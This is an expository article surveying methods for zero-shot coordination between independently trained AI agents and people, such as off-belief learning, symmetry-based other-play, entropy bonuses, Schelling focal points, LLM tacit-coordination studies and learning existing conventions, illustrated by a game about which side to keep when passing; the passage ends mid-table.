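Hu, Lerer and colleagues built the pet game for off-belief learning, a method that needs no list. In training, each agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if a random player had made them, but expects sensible play from then on. A random player would light the bulb as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light, and Alice removes the wall. Every pairing scored 5 points. Developers can then repeat the training with the new policy in place of the random player, so that moves regain meaning one step at a time. In Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 20.85 after the first round to 23.76 after the fourth. Fourth-round agents also averaged 16.76 with a bot trained on records of human games,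 compared with 8.55 for other-play agents.

But off-belief learning guarantees a unique answer only if the players take turns. Hu, Lerer and colleagues give a counterexample with exactly the same payoffs as the passing game. When both agents move only once, at the same time, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play and can settle on either side.

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) builds the symmetry into the network. The network averages its output over relabelled versions of the situation, so it cannot treat symmetric options differently. Using only ten of Hanabi's 120 symmetries, this raised the cross-play score to 16.08, from 15.32 for other-play. A developer can also apply the averaging to a finished agent, but it helps little if the agent is very idiosyncratic. It raised the score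 of self-play agents from 2.52 to only 3.61. Averaging policies that disagree sharply produces something close to random play. In the passing game, for example, the average of "always keep right" and "always keep left" picks each side half the time.

*Expected Return Symmetries*, by Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), has agents discover the symmetries for themselves and defines them more broadly. A relabelling counts if it turns each of the best self-play policies into another that scores equally well, even if it changes the problem itself. These relabellings can connect conventions that differ by more than a swap of colours.

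To find such relabellings, a developer first trains several self-play policies and freezes them. A program then picks two actions to swap and trains a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies score as highly as possible after both changes. The developer uses the relabellings that best preserve the score as the symmetries for ordinary other-play. In the Hanabi experiment, each group had five agents. For each agent in the new group, the program used six frozen policies, tried 64 random swaps and kept the best eleven relabellings.

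| Training | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

In Hanabi, using eleven learned symmetries worked far better than using the complete list of true ones, which suggests that most failures there come from codes unrelated to favouring a colour. The results in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, are less impressive. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the gap between these and the agents' scores with their own partners narrowed mainly because the latter fell from 162 to 28.

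### Rewarding indecision during training

The simplest of the recent methods changes one number in ordinary self-play, the size of the entropy bonus. Many training programs give an agent a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to keep it exploring. With two options, entropy is highest when the agent is equally likely to pick either and zero when it always picks the same one. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus much larger than usual in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*.

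The passing game shows why that might help. With a bonus of weight α, training comes to rest where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)/α)).

At α = 0.4 this equation has two stable solutions, and the agent ends up keeping right about 86% or 14% of the time, depending on where it started. From α = 0.5 upwards the only solution is p = 1/2, so every run ends there. Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative problem in a very broad class has such a threshold. Above it, training always leads to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers an idealised, continuous form of training without neural networks. An earlier version of the paper extended it to training in separate steps, but the team withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

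A large bonus also makes agents erratic, so after training the experimenters had each agent always take its most probable action. They tested this in Hanabi with independent PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using four runs per setting, or five for the five-player game. The small bonus was 0.01, and the large one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Cross-play, small bonus | Cross-play, large bonus | Own partners, large bonus |
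|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The two-player result beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised method derived from off-belief learning. The agents lost very little score to achieve this, since with the small bonus they had scored 24.51 with their own partners. Hanabi evidently has excellent conventions that independent runs can all find.

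A large bonus works less well in other games. Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for removing the wall in the pet game from 3 points to 8. Removing it would still earn 2 points with a partner who always guesses correctly. But under a large bonus, Bob guesses so erratically during training that Alice learns to end the game for 1 point rather than risk the 8. In Yokai, the gap between how well agents played with their own partners and with strangers closed only when the bonus was so large that they hardly learned to play.

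### When there is only left and right

The passing game has just two symmetries: leaving the sides as they are and swapping them. Let the first agent keep right with probability p and the second with probability r. Without a swap, they pass safely with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). If other-play swaps the second agent's sides, the probability is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. These probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/2 for any p and r.

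Every policy therefore has the same other-play score, 1/2, and training has nothing to improve. Even "always keep right" gets this score, so separate runs may settle on opposite sides, just as they do in self-play. The only policy that treats both sides alike is a coin toss, and strangers who use it collide half the time. If a crash scores −10, as in the earlier example, they average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. A large entropy bonus doesn't help either. It brings p close to 1/2, but if the agent then always takes the more probable action, the remaining noise determines which side it always picks.

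Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) make the same point with five cards in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They note that other-play stops agents from having a favourite card but gives them no signal for choosing one.

A third option can help agents match. In one of Muglich and Forkel's tests, two agents choose among three identical levers twice, and each sees the other's first choice. They choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat the choice, and if they don't, both move to the lever that neither has used. With 1 point per match, they earn 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 points on average. With two levers, a mismatch leaves no unused lever, and Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails.

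A small difference between the sides can also be enough for strangers to coordinate, provided that they all perceive it. Suppose passing on the right is worth 1 and passing on the left 0.99. Under self-play, an agent that started with p below about 0.497 would still learn to keep left. Other-play would not help, because swapping sides now changes the payoffs and so no longer counts as a symmetry. But with an entropy bonus of 0.6, every run ends at p ≈ 0.51, and taking the more probable action then makes every agent keep right.

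### The principle in words

Language models can play such games from a written description, without any training on them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave the pet game to several models, mostly about a year old. Mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that there was no reason to prefer either code, but still used the light, with "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Greater capability did not reliably help. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

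The team then instructed every model to follow a shared principle of avoiding any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Models were to test for this by asking whether another, equivalent convention could replace it. With the principle, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine test games, it reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when models wrote a program to play the game instead of choosing each move themselves. It also made models too cautious in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played, because the models kept retreating to the safe option. Hayler and colleagues prefer this kind of failure, which is reasonable when a safe option exists.

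In another of their games, which has no wall to remove, one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and another is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. An agent trained with other-play would ignore the arrow, because the method assumes that strangers share no labels. But agents trained on human writing share many labels, including the words "right" and "left".

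## The case for choosing the option that stands out

If two people had to pull the same lever out of several, and the levers differed only in that one was marked with a red arrow, both would probably pull that one. Other-play ignores this kind of clue. Thomas Schelling built a theory of coordination on people's use of such clues. Equally good options still have different names, positions and histories, and people who can't talk to each other use these differences to find a focal point, the option that each expects the other to choose.

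In the passing game, both agents would keep right because that choice seems obvious to both. They wouldn't need a published rule or a common training method, but they would need enough common background to find the same option obvious.

### How people match without talking

Schelling's evidence came from informal experiments, which Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) describe in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*. He asked people to split $100 into two piles in the same way as an unseen partner. There are 101 ways to do this in whole dollars, yet more than 75% of people made two piles of $50. Asked to name the same positive integer, two people in five said 1. On a three-by-three grid, most people ticked the centre square. On a four-by-four grid, which has no central square, people mostly chose squares on the diagonal from the upper left, most often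 the upper-left corner.

If a share q of people choose an option, two strangers both choose it with probability q², which is lower than q. That probability is about 56% for the equal piles and 16% for the number 1. Both figures are far higher than random choice would achieve, but 16% is too low when a mismatch is dangerous, such as when drivers choose a side of the road.

Schelling thought people found focal points through a mixture of logic and imagination. Logic can explain why people choose the number 1, the smallest positive integer, but not why most people who have to match on a coin say heads. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that "heads has priority by convention" explains little, since it would have worked equally well for tails. A designer therefore can't work out from first principles what people will find obvious, and has to ask them.

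Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this idea in a controlled experiment. One group answered open questions such as "choose a year" or "choose a mountain" while trying to match their partners, and another group answered with no reason to match. The first group matched significantly more often, so shared favourites alone don't explain the matches. In a second experiment, players assigned each circle on a board to one of two squares, trying to make the same assignment as their partner. Many gave each circle to the nearer square, or gave both squares the same number of circles. "The nearer one gets it" is a useful focal point because it can give two agents different roles.

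### Predicting the partner, or finding a rule for both

Economists disagree about how people manage to match. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, they do it by predicting each other's choices. Some players pick what appeals to them, others pick what they think those players will pick, and a third group responds to the second. In team reasoning, each player looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then follows it.

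The theories can imply different choices. One question had the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A player who predicts the other's choice will probably say Florida, the most famous holiday destination. A player looking for a rule might choose the odd one out, Ontario, which is the only one in Canada.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared the theories in two experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each had 14 multiple-choice questions, which people answered under one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what someone else picked, or coordinate with a partner. The measure of success was the coordination index. If n people answer a question and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

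CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The normalised index is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. It is about 1 when people choose at random and equals the number of options when everyone agrees. On the question about states, people in Nottingham scored 1.20 when picking and 2.88 when coordinating, mostly by choosing Florida. The question had five options, so those scores mean they matched 24% and 58% of the time, respectively.

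One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The first was probably the one in Amsterdam, where people averaged 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, which suggests they were doing something other than predicting each other's picks. In Nottingham the averages were much closer, at 1.98 and 2.18. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, also found that the way people reason depends on the game, with team reasoning more common when the best outcome for the pair also paid the two players more equally than the alternatives.

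Neither kind of reasoning is enough by itself for a machine to choose a side of the path. To predict a partner from an unknown maker, an agent needs to know which side that partner would take if it weren't considering anyone else. To use team reasoning, it needs a rule that both agents will think of. Two candidates, "keep right, as most of the world's cars do" and "keep left, because L comes before R", lead to opposite choices.

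### When the two agents want slightly different things

In the passing game, both agents are indifferent between the two sides. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested what happens when players have a slight preference. In one game, they paired students anonymously and had each choose X or Y. Each student earned $5 if the pair matched and nothing if it didn't. In another version, matching on X paid the first player $5 and the second $6, and matching on Y paid the reverse.

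In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran a similar game with the letters A and B. They varied the amount of money and recruited 48 students for each version.

| Experiment | Payoffs for a match | Share choosing the earlier letter | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 and $6 | 33% of first players, 61% of second | 46% |
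| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 and £0.60 | 54% and 46% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £5 and £6 | 50% and 42% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £15 and £18 | 46% and 54% | 50% |

With equal payoffs, people matched well, and very well when the stakes were high. With unequal payoffs, they did no better than tossing coins, even when the stakes were raised thirtyfold. They gave up a lot for the extra dollar. A first player would have earned $5 if both had reliably chosen X, but players in the unequal dollar game averaged about $2.50. In some of Crawford and colleagues' games, a 2% difference in payoffs was enough to bring matching below the coin-toss rate.

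Schelling expected people to accept a conspicuous solution even when it favoured the other side, because both lose if they don't agree. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people look at the payoffs first and use labels only to break ties. In their dollar game, most first players chose Y and most second players chose X, each favouring the option that would pay them a dollar more. Parravano and Poulsen's students didn't favour their own higher payoff, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the unequal payoffs distracted people from the letters, or made them doubt that their partners would use the letters.

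Machines could easily have the same trouble. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor, and because of where their next stops are, one would save a second by keeping right and the other by keeping left. If both run a program that compares payoffs first and uses "right" only to break exact ties, one will keep right and the other left, and they will collide. The programmer would have to make each robot keep right unless it has a strong reason not to. Different makers would then also have to agree on what counts as a strong reason, which is the difficulty that Boutilier's convention had with the puddle.

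### Rules for recognising what stands out

Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster turned focal points into a procedure for machines in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000). They used four properties that a program can check without knowing much about the situation:

- uniqueness: it is the only option with some property, such as the only box with a lid;
- uniqueness complement: it is the only option without some property, such as the only box with no lid;
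- centrality: the other options lie symmetrically around it;
- extremeness: it is the largest, smallest, tallest or otherwise most extreme.

They tested the procedure on two simulated robots that had to choose the same object as a meeting place without communicating. The robots succeeded in a very high percentage of cases. Zuckerman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, later said that this wasn't very surprising, because two agents running the same algorithm must reach the same answer.

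Even that requires both agents to see the options in the same way. Zuckerman and colleagues illustrate their own version of the rules with the numbers 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13. They merge the two uniqueness rules into one, called singularity, and add a rule that favours the first option. An option gets a point for being first, for being in the middle of the list, and for being the largest or smallest. It also gets a point for each of three singular properties: being odd, being prime, and having an unusual number of digits. In the order given, 100 wins. If a second robot sorts the same numbers before applying the same rules, 8 wins:

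| Number | Points in the order 15, 18, 100, 8, 13 | Points in the order 8, 13, 15, 18, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 |

Zuckerman and colleagues were more interested in partners who don't run the algorithm. They built three simple games in which a machine had to match a person. In one, players saw a grid with three identical piles of money and tried to pick the pile that most others would pick. More than 275 people played about 3,000 rounds of it. The researchers then trained a program to predict people's choices from scores for centrality, extremeness, firstness and singularity. Across the three games, its predictions were right 35% more often than those of fixed rules, and 40% to 80% more often than those of a program trained on raw descriptions of the games. So general rules of prominence do help predict people's choices, but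 the weight of each rule has to be learned from data.

With only two options, the rules of uniqueness conflict. If a path has a handrail only on the right, the right is the only side with a handrail and the left is the only side without one, so both sides stand out. The same is true of any property that only one side has. Choosing the most central place is worse, because the agents would meet head-on in the middle of the path. The rules work here only if the agents agree on which takes priority, and that order of priority is itself a convention.

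### What stands out to language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might pick up human focal points without anyone programming them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The main analysis covers seven models with publicly downloadable weights, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. All seven are at least a year old, though the team also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. In the "coordinate" version, the instructions described the model's partner as another language model.

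When the team merged the answers of the three large Llama models, and separately those of the two large Qwen models, the normalised coordination index came out as follows:

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
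| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people in matching answers is largest in the "pick" condition, where nobody is trying to match. People's answers vary with their tastes, while models with similar training give similar answers. When people try to coordinate, they catch up. Models from one family agreed more often than models from several. With all seven models pooled, they still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

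Some of the models' agreement may come from their habit of often choosing whichever option came first in the list, which would not help them match a stranger. With five options and only three orderings, a model that always chooses the first option can score 1.63 even if a different option comes first each time, although the order contains no information. With many random orderings, the same habit would score about 1. It doesn't account for the highest scores, but it makes a score of 1.8 less impressive.

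Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium or high produced no clear improvement in coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option. At other times it found a reason that few partners would share. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while models often chose 1979, the only prime number. When told to think of Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose 1978, because the local football club had won the league that year. With enough knowledge, one can find something unique about any of the five years, which may be why longer reasoning doesn't help models coordinate.

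Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the instructions. One recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. A second described Kraus's four properties and ranked them by priority. A third told the model that it and its partner came from Nottingham or Amsterdam, and to choose as a person from there would. The cultural advice worked best overall. It raised Qwen's "coordinate" score from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. Adding Kraus's properties lowered the Nottingham scores on the same task, to 2.05 for Llama and 1.77 for Qwen.

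A group can have a high index and still fail to match anyone outside it. On the question about states, the models tended to take the first option. When told to choose the most distinctive one, they almost always said Ontario, and scored 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as people's 2.88. But the people mostly said Florida, so a model and a person would usually have given different answers.

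The team measured this problem by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Only about half of the pairs in an even mix join a person with a model, so for the Nottingham average to fall by 0.87, those pairs must have matched about as rarely as random choosers, or more rarely. The advice about culture reduced the gap to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

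The models did better in a bargaining game where the board's layout provided the clue. Two players see numbered discs on a board and assign each disc to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues played GPT-oss-120B against recorded choices from 93 students. The model behaved much like a program that assigns each disc to the nearer player. As first player, it earned 29.1 points and its human partners earned 31.7, compared with 23.8 and 27.6 when both players were people.

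However, accommodating partners are easy to exploit. One program claimed every disc for itself. As first player, it earned 37.5, while its human partners lost 11.1. When two such programs met, each lost 20.8. A robot maker that cares only about its own deliveries would have a reason to build such a program, until its competitors did the same.

Aharon and colleagues also tested models on search and rescue, but they measured how accurately a model predicted a missing hiker's location, not whether two agents chose the same point. The model saw a map of the area where the hiker had gone missing and predicted one point where searchers would find the person. The score was the distance between that point and the place where searchers had found the hiker. Across 65 real cases, the best-performing instructions to look for prominent places brought the prediction only 11 metres closer on average. The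 gain was 170 metres in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5, shown the true location, judged that it was near a prominent feature, but a search team wouldn't know beforehand which cases those were.

### Whether "right" stands out enough

The experiments with letters are the best guide to a choice between two labelled sides. At the lowest stakes, 85% of people chose A. If the same share of agents kept right, the clash formula gives 2 × 0.854 × 0.146, or about one collision in four meetings. At the highest stakes, 98% chose A, which would still mean about one collision in 25 meetings. In the earlier example, where a crash is ten times as bad as a safe pass is good, keeping right was worth the risk only if at least 93% of partners did the same. Only the high-stakes players reach that threshold. If the crash is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.2%, and neither group reaches it.

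People matched better when more depended on it, which is encouraging, but the 98% figure represents 47 of 48 students, and the true share could easily be 90%. The students also risked only the loss of a prize, not a crash, and they did not have the option of stopping.

"Right" may well be a weaker focal point than "A", because the letters have one obvious order, while the clues for choosing a side of a path conflict. Most people are right-handed and most countries drive on the right, but English speakers usually say "left or right" and read from the left. A model that favours the first option may therefore keep left because a programmer typed "left" first.

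Informal polls by Opper, an AI company, hint at this. In one, several models had to steer a dot along a line by voting Left, which was option A, or Right, which was option B. In the first round they needed to split their votes rather than match. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted Left, and another model considered Right a reasonable choice because many models might default to A. In a second Opper poll, one model cited the order of the options as a reason to vote Left. These are single answers, and because Left always came first, they can't show whether the word or its position attracted the models.

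A proper test would give the passing game to models from different developers, list each side first half the time, and record how many models keep right. Even if every model kept right, it would take about 370 independent choices to show with 95% confidence that more than 99.2% do. Repeated answers from one model wouldn't count as independent, because the question is whether different developers' models agree.

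Choosing the option that stands out helps even less when two agents meet at a gap wide enough for only one. If "go" is the obvious choice, it is obvious to both agents, so both go. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found that copies of a single model can deadlock in 90% of runs when they have to share resources. The agents need a clue that distinguishes them, such as "the nearer one goes first", which works only if one of them is nearer.

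What stands out also depends on place. A British driver and a Swedish one may each find their own side of the road obvious. The advice about culture helped the language models partly because it told them where their partner came from. An agent that knows it is in Nottingham can do better by looking at which side the traffic uses than by asking which side sounds more natural, though pedestrians there may keep to a different side from cars.

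## The case for learning the convention already in use

Most agents, like a car arriving in Nottingham, join a population that settled on one option long ago. According to the fourth view, they should find out which option that is and conform. In the passing game, a newcomer watches a few meetings and then keeps to the same side as everyone else.

A newcomer that learns the convention already in use needs no authority or agreement with other developers, and it doesn't have to consider which option looks obvious. But this works only if a convention exists and the next agent it meets follows it too.

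### How a population settles without a law

On Saturday mornings in Madison, Wisconsin, farm stalls narrow the pavement around the Capitol square, and shoppers all walk around it anticlockwise. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a university lecture chapter, gives this as an example of a rule that people adopted over the years and now enforces itself, because anyone walking clockwise has to push through the crowd. In *The Economics of Convention* (1996), the economist Peyton Young imagines life without such rules, where drivers would have to get out and negotiate which side to take whenever two vehicles approached each other.

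Three years earlier, Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, had shown how a group could arrive at a convention with very little reasoning and no common knowledge. In his model, now called adaptive play, members of a large population meet in pairs, over and over. In the passing game it works like this:

1. Chance picks two members to meet.
2. Each recalls a random sample of the population's recent meetings.
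3. Each chooses the side that most people in its sample chose, and tosses a coin if the sample is evenly split.
4. Occasionally an agent ignores its sample and chooses at random. Young calls this a mistake.

The two agents usually see different samples, so unlike the identical robots at the gap, they aren't bound to make the same choices. Random variation between samples shifts the population slightly toward one option. Later samples then contain more of that option, which shifts the population further toward it.

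The lecture chapter works through the smallest version, in which everyone remembers exactly the last two meetings, or four choices. Without mistakes, the population always ends up entirely on one side:

| The last two meetings, older one first | Chance that everyone ends up keeping left | Chance that everyone ends up keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four of the choices were left | 100% | 0% |
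| Both kept right, then both kept left | 80% | 20% |
| One of each, then one of each | 50% | 50% |
| Both kept left, then both kept right | 20% | 80% |
| Three or four of the choices were right | 0% | 100% |

The order matters because agents forget older meetings first. Suppose two agents both keep left, and then the next two both keep right. Left and right are then tied in memory, so each agent in the next pair tosses a coin. Their meeting replaces the one on the left in everyone's memory, so right has a majority unless both coins came up left.

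Mistakes keep conventions from being permanent. If each agent chooses at random a tenth of the time, this tiny population spends about 40% of its time with only left in memory, 40% with only right, and the rest in between. If agents choose at random once in 10,000 times, a population that starts on the left has a 99.3% chance of being on the left a million meetings later, but over a trillion meetings it spends equal time on each side.

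According to Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, a population playing a symmetric game with two options spends most of its time, over the very long run, at the risk-dominant one. This is the option with the higher expected payoff for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to choose either, even if the advantage is slight. In the short run, though, people can be stuck with the worse option. Sweden drove on the left for decades in cars built for driving on the right, and the change came through an Act of Parliament rather than an accumulation of drivers' mistakes.

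People in laboratory experiments settle on conventions in roughly this way. Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which pairs of strangers saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty if they didn't. Each trial had 24 to 96 people and 25 rounds, and nobody knew how many others were taking part or whom they had been paired with. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name was dominant by the tenth round in a typical trial and had replaced all the others by the 24th. When people were arranged in a ring and paired only with their four nearest neighbours, five local names had formed by the tenth round, with contested borders between them.

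The penalty for a mismatch in that experiment had to be small because people learned from their mismatches, whereas on a road each mismatch would be a crash. Adaptive play explains how a population came to have a convention, but I wouldn't recommend it for a fleet of vehicles that doesn't have one yet. The case for learning is much stronger for a newcomer, who can learn the existing convention without repeating the collisions other people had while establishing it.

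### Which side people walk on

Pedestrians are a good test of the theory because in most places no law governs where they walk. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues had 40 people walk up and down a corridor 1.75 metres wide in a Bordeaux hospital. Some walked alone, some walked around a person standing in the middle, and some met a person coming the other way. Walkers slowed down mainly in head-on encounters, where they had to choose a side. They slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right, and the preference was significantly stronger when both people were moving.

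A simple calculation suggests why meeting someone would strengthen a weak preference. Suppose each person leans right 60% of the time, and the two hesitate and try again whenever they lean in conflicting directions. On each try, both lean right with probability 0.36 and both lean left with probability 0.16, so they pass on the right in 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of meetings.

The same team filmed a shopping street in Bordeaux from above and tracked 2,670 people. People walking in opposite directions formed separate lanes, one on each side of the street. When few people were about, they used the whole width almost evenly, so the habit seems to show only when people meet often. *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* (2016) derives a similar condition mathematically. In its model, each walker weighs a personal preference against the embarrassment of picking the wrong side. The crowd develops a norm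 on its own only when people's attention to each other's preferences is above a critical level.

Moussaïd and colleagues interpret the preference for one side as a convention that people inherit by imitation. They argue that it doesn't simply match the side cars drive on, since pedestrians keep right in some parts of Great Britain, where cars drive on the left. In Japan, people prefer the left. They suggest testing the idea on young children, or in crowded places that have never had car traffic.

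Later experiments found a modest preference for one side. In *Go left or right?* (2019), people standing on a circle walked to the opposite point and had to avoid each other in the middle. They went right in 68.75% of cases. One participant always went left, but repeated trials showed that the population wasn't simply a mix of people who always went right and people who always went left. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), conducted in Japan, 17 to 20 of 32 people turned left to avoid a box in a corridor, depending on the box. The researchers suggest a link with Japan's traffic rules and its habit of passing on the left in subway stations. The results lean in that direction, but if all 32 people had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would still occur about one time in five.

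A 69% preference for keeping right is a poor convention for a robot. Two people who chose independently at that rate would pick conflicting sides in 43% of meetings (by the clash formula, 2 × 0.6875 × 0.3125). Pedestrians can manage with such a weak convention because they are slow and can correct themselves in the last few steps. A delivery robot that accurately learned "keep right" from them would still pick the conflicting side in nearly a third of its encounters.

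### Self-play with a few observations

A developer who wants a car to follow local custom could record other drivers and train the car to copy them. That takes a lot of data, because the car also has to learn to steer, brake and find its way. Self-play can teach these skills in simulation, but the car may learn to drive on the wrong side of the road.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combine the two. The agent trains against copies of itself as usual, while also earning credit for assigning a high probability to actions that members of the real population took. For each agent, training raises

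(reward in simulation) + λ × Σ log π(s, a),

where the sum runs over the recorded cases, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action a in situation s, and λ sets how much the records count.

The passing game shows how little data this can take. In plain self-play, where p is the agent's probability of keeping right, the slope 4p − 2 sends every run that starts below 1/2 to the left. Now add n observations of people keeping right. They contribute λn log p, and the slope becomes

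4p − 2 + λn/p.

This is positive for every p as soon as λn exceeds 1/4. With λ = 0.05, six observations are enough for every run to end on the right, wherever it starts. With only two, runs that start with p above about 0.44 end on the right, and the others still end on the left. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, calls this effect a larger "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training reaches the desired convention.

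The runs that still go left have another problem. With two observations, they settle at p ≈ 0.06, where the pull of the data balances the pull of self-play, so the agent has learned a rule that nobody follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich illustrate this danger with five agents who each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, A or B. If one agent is forced to choose A, "one A and four Bs" becomes a stable outcome, which it wasn't before. They propose reducing λ towards zero during training, so that the data influence only the earlier stages, although a constant λ of 1 caused no trouble in their own experiments.

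The experimenters tested the method on a grid where ten agents drove to changing destinations, seeing only their immediate surroundings. An agent gained 1 point for each destination it reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A single agent placed among nine from a run with the other convention scored badly. When training included 20 observations, two of each driver, agents reliably learned to drive on the side the observed drivers used. Twenty observations were far too few for an agent to learn to drive by imitation alone.

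A second experiment allowed many more conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Imitation worked for the speaker, who only had to learn three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn to move to the landmark. Adding a fairly small number of observations to self-play worked for both roles.

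The method can also find conventions that self-play misses. In a third game, two agents each earned 5 points for stepping on a stag together and nothing for doing so alone. Either agent could also collect a plant alone for 1 point. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together, because early in training an agent that reaches the stag rarely finds its partner there. Given observations of a population that did hunt, an agent often learned to join in, and it then scored higher than a pair that had trained together without those observations.

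Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the population has a stable convention that everyone follows, which is why 20 observations are enough. If all drivers keep to the same side, a newcomer can learn which side by watching one of them. A careful newcomer would want to check the assumption, and that takes more observations. In the earlier example with a crash cost of 10, keeping right was worthwhile only if about 93% of others did so. To be 95% confident of that, a newcomer would have to see about 40 different drivers keep right and none keep left. With a crash cost of 100, it would have to see about 370. It could see that many in a few minutes on a busy road, but a new type of machine that has met only six others of its kind can't yet be that confident about their convention.

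### Training for every convention at once

Developers often don't know which population their agent will join. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to drive among people who all keep to one side of the road, then struggles among people who keep to the other, even though the two situations are mirror images. The paper's method trains an agent with its existing partners and with relabelled versions of them. An agent whose training partners all keep right also practises in a mirrored world where they all keep left.

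Other-play uses the same relabellings to teach an agent to avoid choices that a stranger couldn't reproduce. In the approach described here, the partner instead keeps its arbitrary habits, and the agent learns to recognise and respond to them.

A lever game shows the benefit of learning the convention already in use. In each of two rounds, two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn 1 point if their choices match. They see each other's first choice before making the second. The experimenters trained one agent with five partners, each of whom always pulled a particular lever, and then tested it with ten partners, one for each lever.

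| Training | Average score with training partners | Average score with all ten partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.6 |
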